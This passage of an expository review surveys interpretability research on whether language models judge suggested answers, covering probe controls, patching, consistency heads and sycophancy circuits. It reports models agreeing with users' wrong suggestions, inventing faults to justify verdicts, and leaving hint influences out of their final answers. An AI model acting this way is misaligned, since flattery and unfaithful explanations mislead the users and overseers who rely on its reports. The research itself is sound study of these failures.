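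The researchers' maze task removes the cue. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the candidate is a proposed final position. Every wrong position is the true end of some other path, as in the crossed test with 408 and 418. The candidate alone gave an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level, as expected without the cue. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 with the full input, so the states contained some information about whether the position fitted the path. On paths of four to six moves, it reached only 0.581.

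Even the AUC of 0.704 doesn't necessarily mean that the model worked out where the ant ended up. It could come from a crude check, such as rejecting a negative coordinate when the ant never moved left or down. That would still test the candidate against the question, though some wrong answers would pass. The AUC also can't distinguish checking the candidate from solving the problem again, because both would leave a verdict that a probe could read.

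### Misplaced threshold, concealed verdict or no verdict

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to find out why.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new cut-off or worked examples |
| Concealed verdict | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the internal states |
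| No verdict | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None of these |

On the logic task, the 0.6B model's problem was mainly a misplaced threshold, since the margin contained most of what the probe could read. The remaining gap of 0.076 between the two suggests a little concealment. It shrank to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. On the long mazes, a linear probe found no verdict, though the model might still solve the maze if it could write out each move. The short mazes are a mixed case, where the margin scored 0.587 and the probe did somewhat better.

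The table does not show one kind of failure. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, so reversing the model's answers would correct most of the errors, whereas no choice of cut-off would help.

The threshold also depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the AUC of the margin changed much less.

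Researchers often claim that models contain information their answers don't reveal. In these experiments, most of this information was in the logits, so anyone who could see the probabilities of YES and NO could find it. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the proportion may differ for other models and tasks.

### Right answers and easy questions

Question difficulty can also mislead a probe study. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. A probe that only detects whether a question is easy will then separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. It would do no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

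In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed reasoning models at intermediate answers, which are answers a model reaches before it continues reasoning. For 17 × 24, a trace might reach 418, continue with "wait" and then reach 408. Another model labelled each intermediate answer as right or wrong. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.84 on competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe trained on school mathematics reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general sign of correctness.

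Still, when the researchers stopped each trace as soon as the probe rated an intermediate answer likely enough to be right, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They concluded that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but don't make full use of this information. However, stopping early on easy questions would also save tokens, and the only other rule they tried, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers, didn't depend on difficulty.

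The probe could also predict correctness before the answer appeared. A tenth of the way towards an intermediate answer, its accuracy was about 65%, compared with 79% at its best. Unless the network has already settled on an answer by then, it has nothing to judge, so the early signal more likely reflects difficulty. About 77% of the intermediate answers on these problems were right, so always predicting "right" would have scored almost as well as the probe's 79%.

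Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is right. For each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut based the prediction on the model's success in other attempts at the same problem, without using the solution itself. The AUC was 0.873, within the range that probe studies report. Bulut also rebuilt an earlier probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a trace. Its AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

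The difference arises because the overall AUC is an average over two kinds of pairs:

AUC<sub>overall</sub> = λ × AUC<sub>same question</sub> + (1 − λ) × AUC<sub>different questions</sub>,

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. A study with one attempt per question has λ = 0, so even a very high AUC can't show that its probe distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

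Bulut's result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who probed the model's states after it had reached an answer that it could judge. Their traces can also contain both right and wrong answers to the same question, which could be compared fairly. Without that comparison, their probe may have detected the question's difficulty, general confidence, a judgement of the answer or a mixture of all three. Bulut predicts that the extra controls would substantially reduce the reported AUCs.

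Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't by itself show that a probe detects more than what is visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared attempts cut off after 48 tokens, before they stated an answer. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on word counts in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe may have used only information visible in the text.

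### A verdict before the question

Kumaran and colleagues probed a model's judgement of complete answers. Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions. It was then shown each question with its own answer in a new prompt, replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct, and answered the question again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The probe read the state at the line break between the answer and the instruction to verify it. In these models, a state depends only on the text up to that point, so the instruction could not have influenced it. The probe still predicted the verdict with an AUC of 0.986 for all answers and 0.958 for wrong answers only. The best prediction without internal states used the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of the answer's tokens and, for the full set of answers, whether the answer was right. Its AUC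 was 0.908 for all answers and 0.715 for wrong ones.

The probe also predicted which wrong answers the model would later change, with an AUC of 0.921. This was only slightly better than the 0.907 from the logits for Y and N.

These high figures show that a probe can predict the model's verdict before the model gives it, even when the verdict is wrong, but they don't show that the verdict is right. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the later difference between the logits for Y and N, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

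Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the verdict depended on the particular answer or only on the question, by replacing the model's answers to 1,929 questions with wrong answers from another source. The model accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those that were related but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. Because the questions were the same each time, the answers must have caused the difference. The probe predicted these verdicts with AUCs of 0.981 to 0.995. Each AUC covers only one kind of wrong answer and so compares verdicts on different questions, which means that uncertainty about hard questions may partly explain the probe's accuracy.

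To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and used them to estimate how reliably the model could answer it. The weights of a probe trained to predict this estimate were almost at right angles to those of the verdict probe. The researchers took this as confirmation that the verdict probe does not simply measure difficulty, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the numbers in a state are correlated, so two probes with very different weights can still produce similar scores. More convincingly, the verdict probe still improved predictions of answer changes when the other predictors included the reliability estimate. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted verdicts with an AUC of just 0.564.

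The probe seems to have detected the model's upcoming judgment of a particular answer, probably mixed with general confidence. It is less clear how the model reached that judgment. When it replaced a wrong answer it had been given, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, so it may have recalled the right answer and compared the suggestion with it.

### Faulty working and stated confidence

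Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used arithmetic problems with several steps. They replaced the result of an earlier step in the conversation with a wrong one, for instance one that was too high by one or ten times too large. They paired each faulty conversation with a correct one for the same problem, so that a probe could not tell the two apart by the problem's difficulty. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without a reasoning trace. In all cases, the probe distinguished faulty conversations from correct ones with an AUC above 0.98.

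The models' replies contained no comparable warning. Without reasoning traces, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models used only the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

The probe clearly detected something other than general confidence or difficulty, but it may not have detected a judgement of the working. It still worked on types of error left out of its training, with AUCs of at least 0.916, which suggests that it didn't rely on a separate cue for each type. However, averaging the states of all tokens before the first layer already gave an AUC of about 0.91. The network has not yet combined any tokens at that point, so the probe could use only which tokens appeared in the prompt. Those tokens alone can reveal some errors, such as a wrong unit or an extra zero. When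 the probe used only the last token's state, the AUC started at 0.500, but most of the improvement came in the first layer, and one layer gives the model little computation for redoing the arithmetic.

The same probe could not predict which faulty conversations would end in a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have got right (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues see this as part of a gap between what a model encodes and what it does. But they had trained the probe to find faults, so it gave high scores to nearly all faulty conversations, whatever the model then answered. A probe trained to predict failures might do better. The models also solved at most 31% of the problems when the working was correct, so there were few right answers that a fault could turn into wrong ones.

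A probe trained on correct conversations can also detect consistency rather than correctness. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks in which a model uses tools over several steps. In the hardest test, every conversation already contained an error. The wrong next steps were consistent with the error, while the right ones contradicted it to correct it. Probes of the internal states did no better than chance at picking the right steps, and some did worse. Similarly, models can accept a wrong solution because its working is coherent. But in the probes' training conversations, the consistent step was usually also the right one, so the probes had little opportunity to learn the difference, and their failure doesn't show that the states contain no information about correctness.

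### Controls for a probe claim

Anyone who claims that a probe has found a judgement of the candidate should be able to point to these controls:

- A test on kinds of question left out of the training, with the layer chosen on the training data alone and shuffled labels for comparison.
- A prediction from the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier using features of the prompt, such as its topic and length. According to the same work, this is the control that probe studies most often omit.
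- A comparison of right and wrong candidates for the same question. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that predictors of whether a program is correct carried over to new tests largely by recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less useful for ranking several programs written for one problem.
- A prediction from the visible text, including the candidate alone and the candidate with the wrong question. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.
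- A comparison with the model's own logits, using a refitted cut-off.
- A clear statement of what the probe predicts. "The candidate is wrong", "the model will reject the candidate" and "the model's verdict is right" are different labels whenever the model makes mistakes. Campos and colleagues trained separate predictors for the correctness of the program and of the verdict, and none of the verdict predictors carried over reliably from one set of programming problems to another.
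- Candidates that are coherent but wrong, and others that are right but contradict an earlier error.
- An intervention on the states, if the claim is that the model uses the information to reach its verdict.

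## What changing the model's internals can show

To find out what information a model uses from its internal state, researchers change part of that state during a run and see whether the answer changes.

### Moving a state from one run to another

Experimenters most often change attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of information from that token and all earlier ones, then adds the result to the current token's state. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. Because a head only adds to the state, an experimenter can remove or replace its contribution and let the rest of the network run normally.

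To ablate an attention head, the experimenter sets its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces the output with the head's output from another run. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 without a reasoning trace and has already written the digit 4. The next digit distinguishes 408 from 418.

1. The experimenter runs the question alone and saves each head's output at the last token. The logit for 0 is 3 higher than the logit for 1, so the model writes 408.
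2. The experimenter adds the remark that a colleague got 418 and runs the model again. The logit for 0 is now 1 lower, so the model writes 418.
3. The experimenter repeats the run with the remark, but replaces one head's output at the last token with the output saved in step 1. The network recomputes everything that depends on it. The logit for 0 is now 2 higher, and the model writes 408 again.

The remark lowered the difference between the logits by 4, and the patch raised it by 3, so the recovery is

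(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully cancelled the remark's effect. Repeating step 3 for every head shows which heads matter most.

If ablating a head makes a model worse at a task, the model probably needs that head for it. If patching the head restores an answer, the head probably carries the signal that made the two runs differ. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that ablation also removes everything else the head does, whereas patching preserves whatever is the same in both runs.

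Patching needs controls too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads, and the other patches the heads being tested with states from a prompt that has the same structure but different content. In the example, the second control could use states from 19 × 22 without a remark. If those also restored 408, the head would probably carry a general signal that someone has made a suggestion, rather than anything about 17 × 24.

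A part of a model may matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because other parts may carry the same information. Kumaran and colleagues found an example at the line break after a candidate answer, where their probe had predicted the verdict. Copying the intact state at that token into a disrupted run restored error detection. But ablating only the line break changed d′ by at most 0.06 at any layer, from a normal value of 1.20. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests that memorised facts have similar backups.

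Changing a model's internals may also put it in states unlike any that occur in a normal run, especially when researchers multiply a head's output or attention weights by a large number, as several of the studies below do.

### Errors that agree with each other

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect wrong sums. In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the working reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model adds a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer, or in both. A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one.

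| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Random verdicts would score 25%, so three of the four models did worse than chance when 16 appeared in both places in the working. But all four were right every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

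Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts with a fast approximation of patching. A few hundred connections between components, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the models' preference between "valid" and "invalid". The components they link include attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads. One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B has high attention weights between the digits of the final answer and the digits of the sum when they match, and low weights when they differ. If both are the same wrong number, such as 16, its weights look the same as for a correct solution.

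To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers took prompts with 16 in both places and replaced the attention weights of six heads with those from a run where only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors. The other three models also improved when the researchers did the same with two to six heads in each. For comparison, they also replaced the weights of random heads.

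This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict. The patched model received the attention pattern for mismatched digits, and it rejected a solution whose digits matched. It had not become better at arithmetic, and the same patch would presumably make it reject a correct solution too. The researchers also multiplied the copied weights by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's weights for a token normally add up to one, so no ordinary run could produce this pattern.

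The models failed to use their own arithmetic, apparently because they finished it too late. The connections that matter for completing a sum are mostly in the higher layers, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B a probe could read the correct result only there. The models compare digits in the middle layers, before they have finished computing 13.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the result to an earlier layer. In "5 + 8 = 16", Qwen processes the 1 and the 6 as separate tokens. At the 1, the higher layers should already predict 3 as the next digit. The researchers added the layer 22 state at the 1 to the layer 1 state at the 6. The middle layers then had access to both the digit the model would have written and the digit in the prompt. Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on errors in the sum alone. Llama improved less.

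In effect, the added state let the model re-solve the sum and compare. A normal run has no connection from layer 22 back to layer 1, but a model can get around this by writing down its result, because every written token enters at the first layer. The finding therefore applies most clearly to small models that give a verdict immediately, and may not hold for models that write out their reasoning first.

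These models reject a wrong answer because two numbers on the page don't match. That is a real check, but it never uses the question. An experimenter who tested Qwen2.5-Math only with single errors would have measured 99% accuracy and might have concluded that it checks sums.

### Copying against recall

For factual questions, the usual alternative to copying a suggestion is recalling an answer from training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts for which copying and recall would give different answers. For example, a prompt said that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Over 62,992 such prompts, the small model Pythia-1.4b gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time.

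They then looked for heads that raised the logit of one city relative to the other. Multiplying one head's output by −0.7, which reverses its effect, increased copying to 86% and reduced recall to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising recall from 43% to 50%.

The words this head promotes most strongly are largely geographical, so "a head for truth" would be too broad a description. When Yu and colleagues made the same change and tested the model on facts from other fields, it copied and recalled answers less often and gave more invalid ones.

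Later work found other heads that seemed to suppress false statements in the prompt. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined these heads using prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the researchers multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by ten, the number rose to 5,274. Changing random heads in the same layers did not have this effect at moderate strengths. At a factor of 100, the model gave only 70 true answers and its output broke down.

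The researchers then put the true answer in the prompt, so that the model only had to repeat it. Strengthening the heads tenfold reduced the share of true answers to below 70%, although it should have made little difference if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. The heads therefore suppress copying whether the copied word is right or wrong. This is the internal equivalent of a habit of disagreeing, which testing with correct suggestions also reveals.

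Even the increase in true answers was only partly due to recall. The model had often switched from copying one word in the prompt to copying another. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was already part of the subject's name, as in a question about who developed the Apple A5. At a factor of ten, the model answered 71% of those prompts correctly but only 23% of the rest.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared the two directions more systematically in three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's state when the prompt contained a sentence irrelevant to the question and its state when the sentence gave a false answer. Adding a multiple of this difference to the state pushed the model towards recall, and subtracting it pushed the model towards copying.

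A multiple of 3 was enough to induce copying. It worked at each of the three places tested (the subject, the suggested answer and the last token) and hardly affected the fluency of the text. Restoring recall took a multiple of 30, worked only at the suggested answer, and made the text much less fluent. This fits the earlier finding that recall was difficult to strengthen with a single head.

"Easier" here refers to the size and side effects of the push, not to the success rates, which were higher for recall. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B reached at most 34% copying and 66% recall. The two tests also used different prompts, with vague mentions of the wrong answer in the copying test and confident false claims in the recall test. Both tests told the model to copy an answer from the text if there was one, so it may well need a stronger push to ignore the text.

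### How a user's suggestion reaches the answer

A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may have failed to register the error, or may have registered it and agreed anyway. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this using multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then swapped internal states between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping in one direction reduced agreement by 36%, and swapping in the other raised it to 47%.

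The swap took place at layer 32, the model's last, where the state contains little besides the chosen answer. Swapping it therefore mostly replaces one run's answer with the other's, and doesn't show how the opinion influenced that answer. Converting the states at intermediate layers into logits was more informative. When the prompt contained an opinion, the correct answer never built up a strong lead, so the model doesn't seem to have settled on the correct answer and then dropped it.

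Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the error. In twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between correct and wrong user opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 did. When Pandey replaced the true and false statements with a factual task that didn't require judging correctness, only 5 did. These findings can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, since a model could register that B is false without having retrieved the right answer.

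Setting the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the model resist wrong suggestions. It is less clear whether they do this by signalling an error, because the model judged isolated statements just as well without them. The model may have other ways to judge such statements, or the heads may mainly control how readily it agrees. Measuring agreement with correct opinions would help decide between these explanations. If that rose as much as agreement with false ones, the ablation lowered the model's threshold for agreeing without changing how well it distinguishes correct opinions from false ones.

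In models with 70 billion parameters, ablating the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary, but patching them still restored the original behaviour. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. Ablation may therefore be least informative in the large models that people use as judges.

Chen and colleagues traced the suggestion's effect inside three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly without a suggestion but got wrong after reading "I believe the answer is (B)". To separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter, they built a third version of each question, which had no opinion but swapped the letters of two options so that B became the correct answer.

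The model answers B both when the letters are swapped and when the prompt includes an opinion, but for different reasons. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token's state from the original question into the version with swapped letters had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. Patching it into the version with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

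Individual heads in these early layers accounted for most of the effect. Chen and colleagues selected only questions on which Llama agreed with the wrong opinion, about a third of those it could reliably answer correctly. Patching the four strongest heads reduced agreement on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B spread the signal across more heads, and patching ten reduced agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

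The heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for instance saying "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen". They seem to carry a pointer to one of the options, which later heads use to retrieve the answer. A challenge can change an answer in a different way from a suggestion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them appeared to suppress the model's original answer.

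The patch replaces the early heads' output with what it would have been if the user had given no opinion, so the later layers choose an answer much as they would have without one. The answers improve because the model could already answer correctly without the suggestion. The patch turns a model that copies the candidate into one that ignores it. It should block correct suggestions just as well, including on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Finding and blocking a suggestion's route through the model explains how copying happens, but it isn't evidence that the model judges suggestions. A suggestion can also influence the working that leads to an answer. The next section describes a case in which researchers traced a model working back from a hint.

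### An intervention that would show judging

Stronger evidence would be finding a part of the model whose removal makes it accept wrong suggested answers, but doesn't change its verdicts on correct ones or the answers it gives without a suggestion. The model would need that part to tell wrong suggestions from correct ones. If the answers it gives without a suggestion also got worse, the model would more likely be using that part to do the sum.

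The requirement about correct candidates is hard to test because the verdicts on them may hardly change, whether an ablation damages the model's discrimination or only makes it more lenient. Suppose a model rejects 90% of wrong candidates and 5% of correct ones, and after an ablation it rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. If the ablation damaged discrimination, the model might still reject 5% of correct candidates, and d′ would fall from 2.9 to 1.4. If the ablation only made the model more lenient, d′ would stay at 2.9 and the false rejection rate would fall to about 0.1%. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs to test several hundred correct candidates or compare the logits, which would shift towards acceptance for correct candidates too if the model had only become more lenient.

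Patching can then show what information the part carries. Suppose the model sees 17 × 24 with the correct answer, 408, and accepts it. The experimenter replaces the part's state in that run with its state from a run on 19 × 22, whose answer is 418. The table shows the expected verdict on 408 if the rest of the model uses the new state normally.

| What the state carries | Taken from 19 × 22 with 408 (wrong) | Taken from 19 × 22 with 418 (correct) |
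|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Rejects | Accepts |
| The candidate | Accepts | Rejects |
| The model's own answer | Rejects | Rejects |
| Nothing relevant | Accepts | Accepts |

Only a state that carries the verdict gives the pattern in the top row. The experimenter would need many pairs of questions, since a single pair could produce that pattern by chance. Even then, the model might reach its verdict either by solving the question again or by checking the suggested answer. To find out which, the experimenter could disrupt the states that carry the model's own answer and see whether its verdicts stay the same.

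Kumaran and colleagues came closest to the ablation test, because they measured d′ on a mixture of right and wrong answers. When they ablated the last token of the candidate in the early and middle layers, d′ fell from 1.20 to about −0.2, so the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. From layer 30 onwards, the same ablation did not lower d′, presumably because the information had already moved to other tokens. But ablating that token also removes part of the candidate, as the researchers acknowledge, so d′ may have fallen in the earlier layers because the model could no longer read the answer. At the line break, where they could alter the state without damaging the candidate, ablation had no effect. A decisive test would have to remove the evaluation from all the places that carry it and leave the candidate readable.

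## What the model's stated reasons can show

Suppose a colleague works out 17 × 24 as "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 418", and a model replies that 418 is wrong because the addition in step 3 is wrong. Before treating this reply as evidence of judgement, a reader needs to know whether 418 is wrong, whether the addition is wrong, and whether the model rejected 418 because of that error.

A model that blames step 2 and claims that 17 × 4 is 78 is right to reject the answer, but the error it names is invented. Another model might work out 408 by itself, find that 418 doesn't match, and only then look for an error in the working. The error it names is real, but it would have rejected 418 without finding it.

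We can check the verdict against an answer key and redo the addition to see whether the fault is real, but it is much harder to find out what led to the verdict. If a model writes its verdict first, without a reasoning trace, the explanation that follows cannot have influenced it.

### Right verdicts with invented faults

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software security. A program releases a record from memory and then passes the record's name to a logging function, which is an error because the memory may no longer hold the name. A model correctly called the code vulnerable but located the error in an earlier function, which it claimed had already released the record. That function releases nothing, although an outdated comment in the code suggests that it releases the record. A programmer who followed the model's explanation would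 leave the real error in place.

Hu and colleagues had two security experts read four models' explanations for 64 functions with errors of this kind and for the repaired versions. They report that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but that figure is hard to reconstruct from their breakdown. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of replies contained unverifiable claims. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside knowledge, such as known bugs. It did so in 44% of its replies, and 61% of those claims were wrong. Many of the correct verdicts were also close to guesses, since accuracy was between 46% and 60% and the models called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs. A model that calls all code vulnerable still has to name some fault in its explanation.

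Invented faults are easier to spot when the answer is right. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. It got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions, accepting or rejecting each one with a written critique. After a rejection, Gemini revised its solution once.

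| Reviewer | Rejects wrong answers (of 48) | Rejects correct answers (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors, but largely because it rejected so many answers. Its d′ was about 1.5, against 2.2 for gpt-oss-20b, although the second figure is imprecise because it rests on a single false rejection. In 18 of its 59 rejections, Gemini gave reasons for rejecting a correct answer. Some of those critiques may have pointed to real gaps in the working, but others were plainly wrong. For a problem whose answer is 17, Gemini wrote that 17 circles could not all be distinct, citing a theorem about circles and triangles. It then followed this critique and changed the answer to 7. In total, it changed the answer after 3 of the 18 false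 rejections, each time to a wrong one. The other 15 did no harm only because the revisions kept the original answer.

Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, instead often repeated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. In one case it praised each step of a solution that reached 6, when the correct answer was 133. Tanveer picked these examples because they were clear, so they don't show how common such critiques are. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they couldn't check the early steps of a long one.

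*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Critics that endorsed wrong answers had mostly checked too little, for instance by repeating a claim as if they had verified it. Critics that rejected correct programs had stepped through the code, made a mistake along the way, and based an objection on the result. Such an objection looks like careful checking, and a reader has to step through the code again to find that it is baseless.

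### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gives examples in which the verdict is right but the explanation contradicts it. In one, the problem is to count the triples of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* from 1 to 5 for which (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *c*) is not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, and the suggested answer was 54. Qwen3-8B, acting as the verifier, returned "incorrect". Its feedback first called 54 a mistake, but then calculated the correct count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the answer was "actually correct". Someone who recorded only the verdict would conclude that the model had caught the error.

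Wu and Raghunathan point out that training on final answers can teach a verifier to tell whether a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. A flaw is easier to find with a correct solution for comparison, so they showed the model a reference solution, collected the feedback it wrote, and trained a copy to write similar feedback without the reference.

The trained verifier can still report an error that isn't there. In another problem, a slow watch shows that 140 hours have passed, and the candidate answer treated this as 140 hours of real time. The trained verifier correctly rejected the answer, but its feedback first called 140 hours a miscalculation and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. It then addressed the actual error, which was ignoring the difference between the watch's time and real time.

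Even imperfect feedback gave the solver, on average, useful information beyond the verdict. In one experiment, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the feedback. On hard problems, the untrained model's feedback raised the final success rate by 5.2 percentage points compared with only saying that the solution appeared to be incorrect. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points.

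### When the named fault is the planted one

The fault a model states is much better evidence if the experimenter put it there. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was impossible because the researchers had changed a single value or assumption, for example by raising a load above the point where the beam collapses. The model has to accept or reject part of the problem statement rather than a suggested answer, but the choice is similar.

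Thirteen of the models together rejected impossible problems 279 times, and 275 of those replies named the planted flaw. A model that rejected problems out of habit would have no way to identify the faulty value. The remaining model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, and each time cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand. Its false rejections already suggested that it wasn't judging the problems, and its stated reasons confirm this.

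Naming the planted flaw shows that the model found it, but not that it noticed the flaw first. The model could have got stuck on the calculation and then looked for the cause. A problem with two errors that cancel out, as in the earlier example, can help show which happened first.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

To test whether reasoning traces report what influenced an answer, researchers often add a known influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option. Different hints attributed the option to a Stanford professor, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, or to a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option.

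This happened in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether these traces acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. A reviewer may therefore be least likely to mention the influences common in ordinary use, such as an expert's opinion or its own previous draft.

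These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second classifier, which looked for keywords first, gave a figure of 97.3% for the professor. Most traces evidently mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often didn't count the mention as an acknowledgement that the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A trace that begins "The colleague got 418, let me check" also mentions the suggestion without acknowledging any influence. Young ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

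By a keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgements of the hint in final answers, but final answers usually leave out most of the trace, which could explain much of the gap. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets a less complete account of what influenced it.

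### How a hint works through the reasoning

A reasoning trace that omits a hint can still help produce the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong option at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they selected a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

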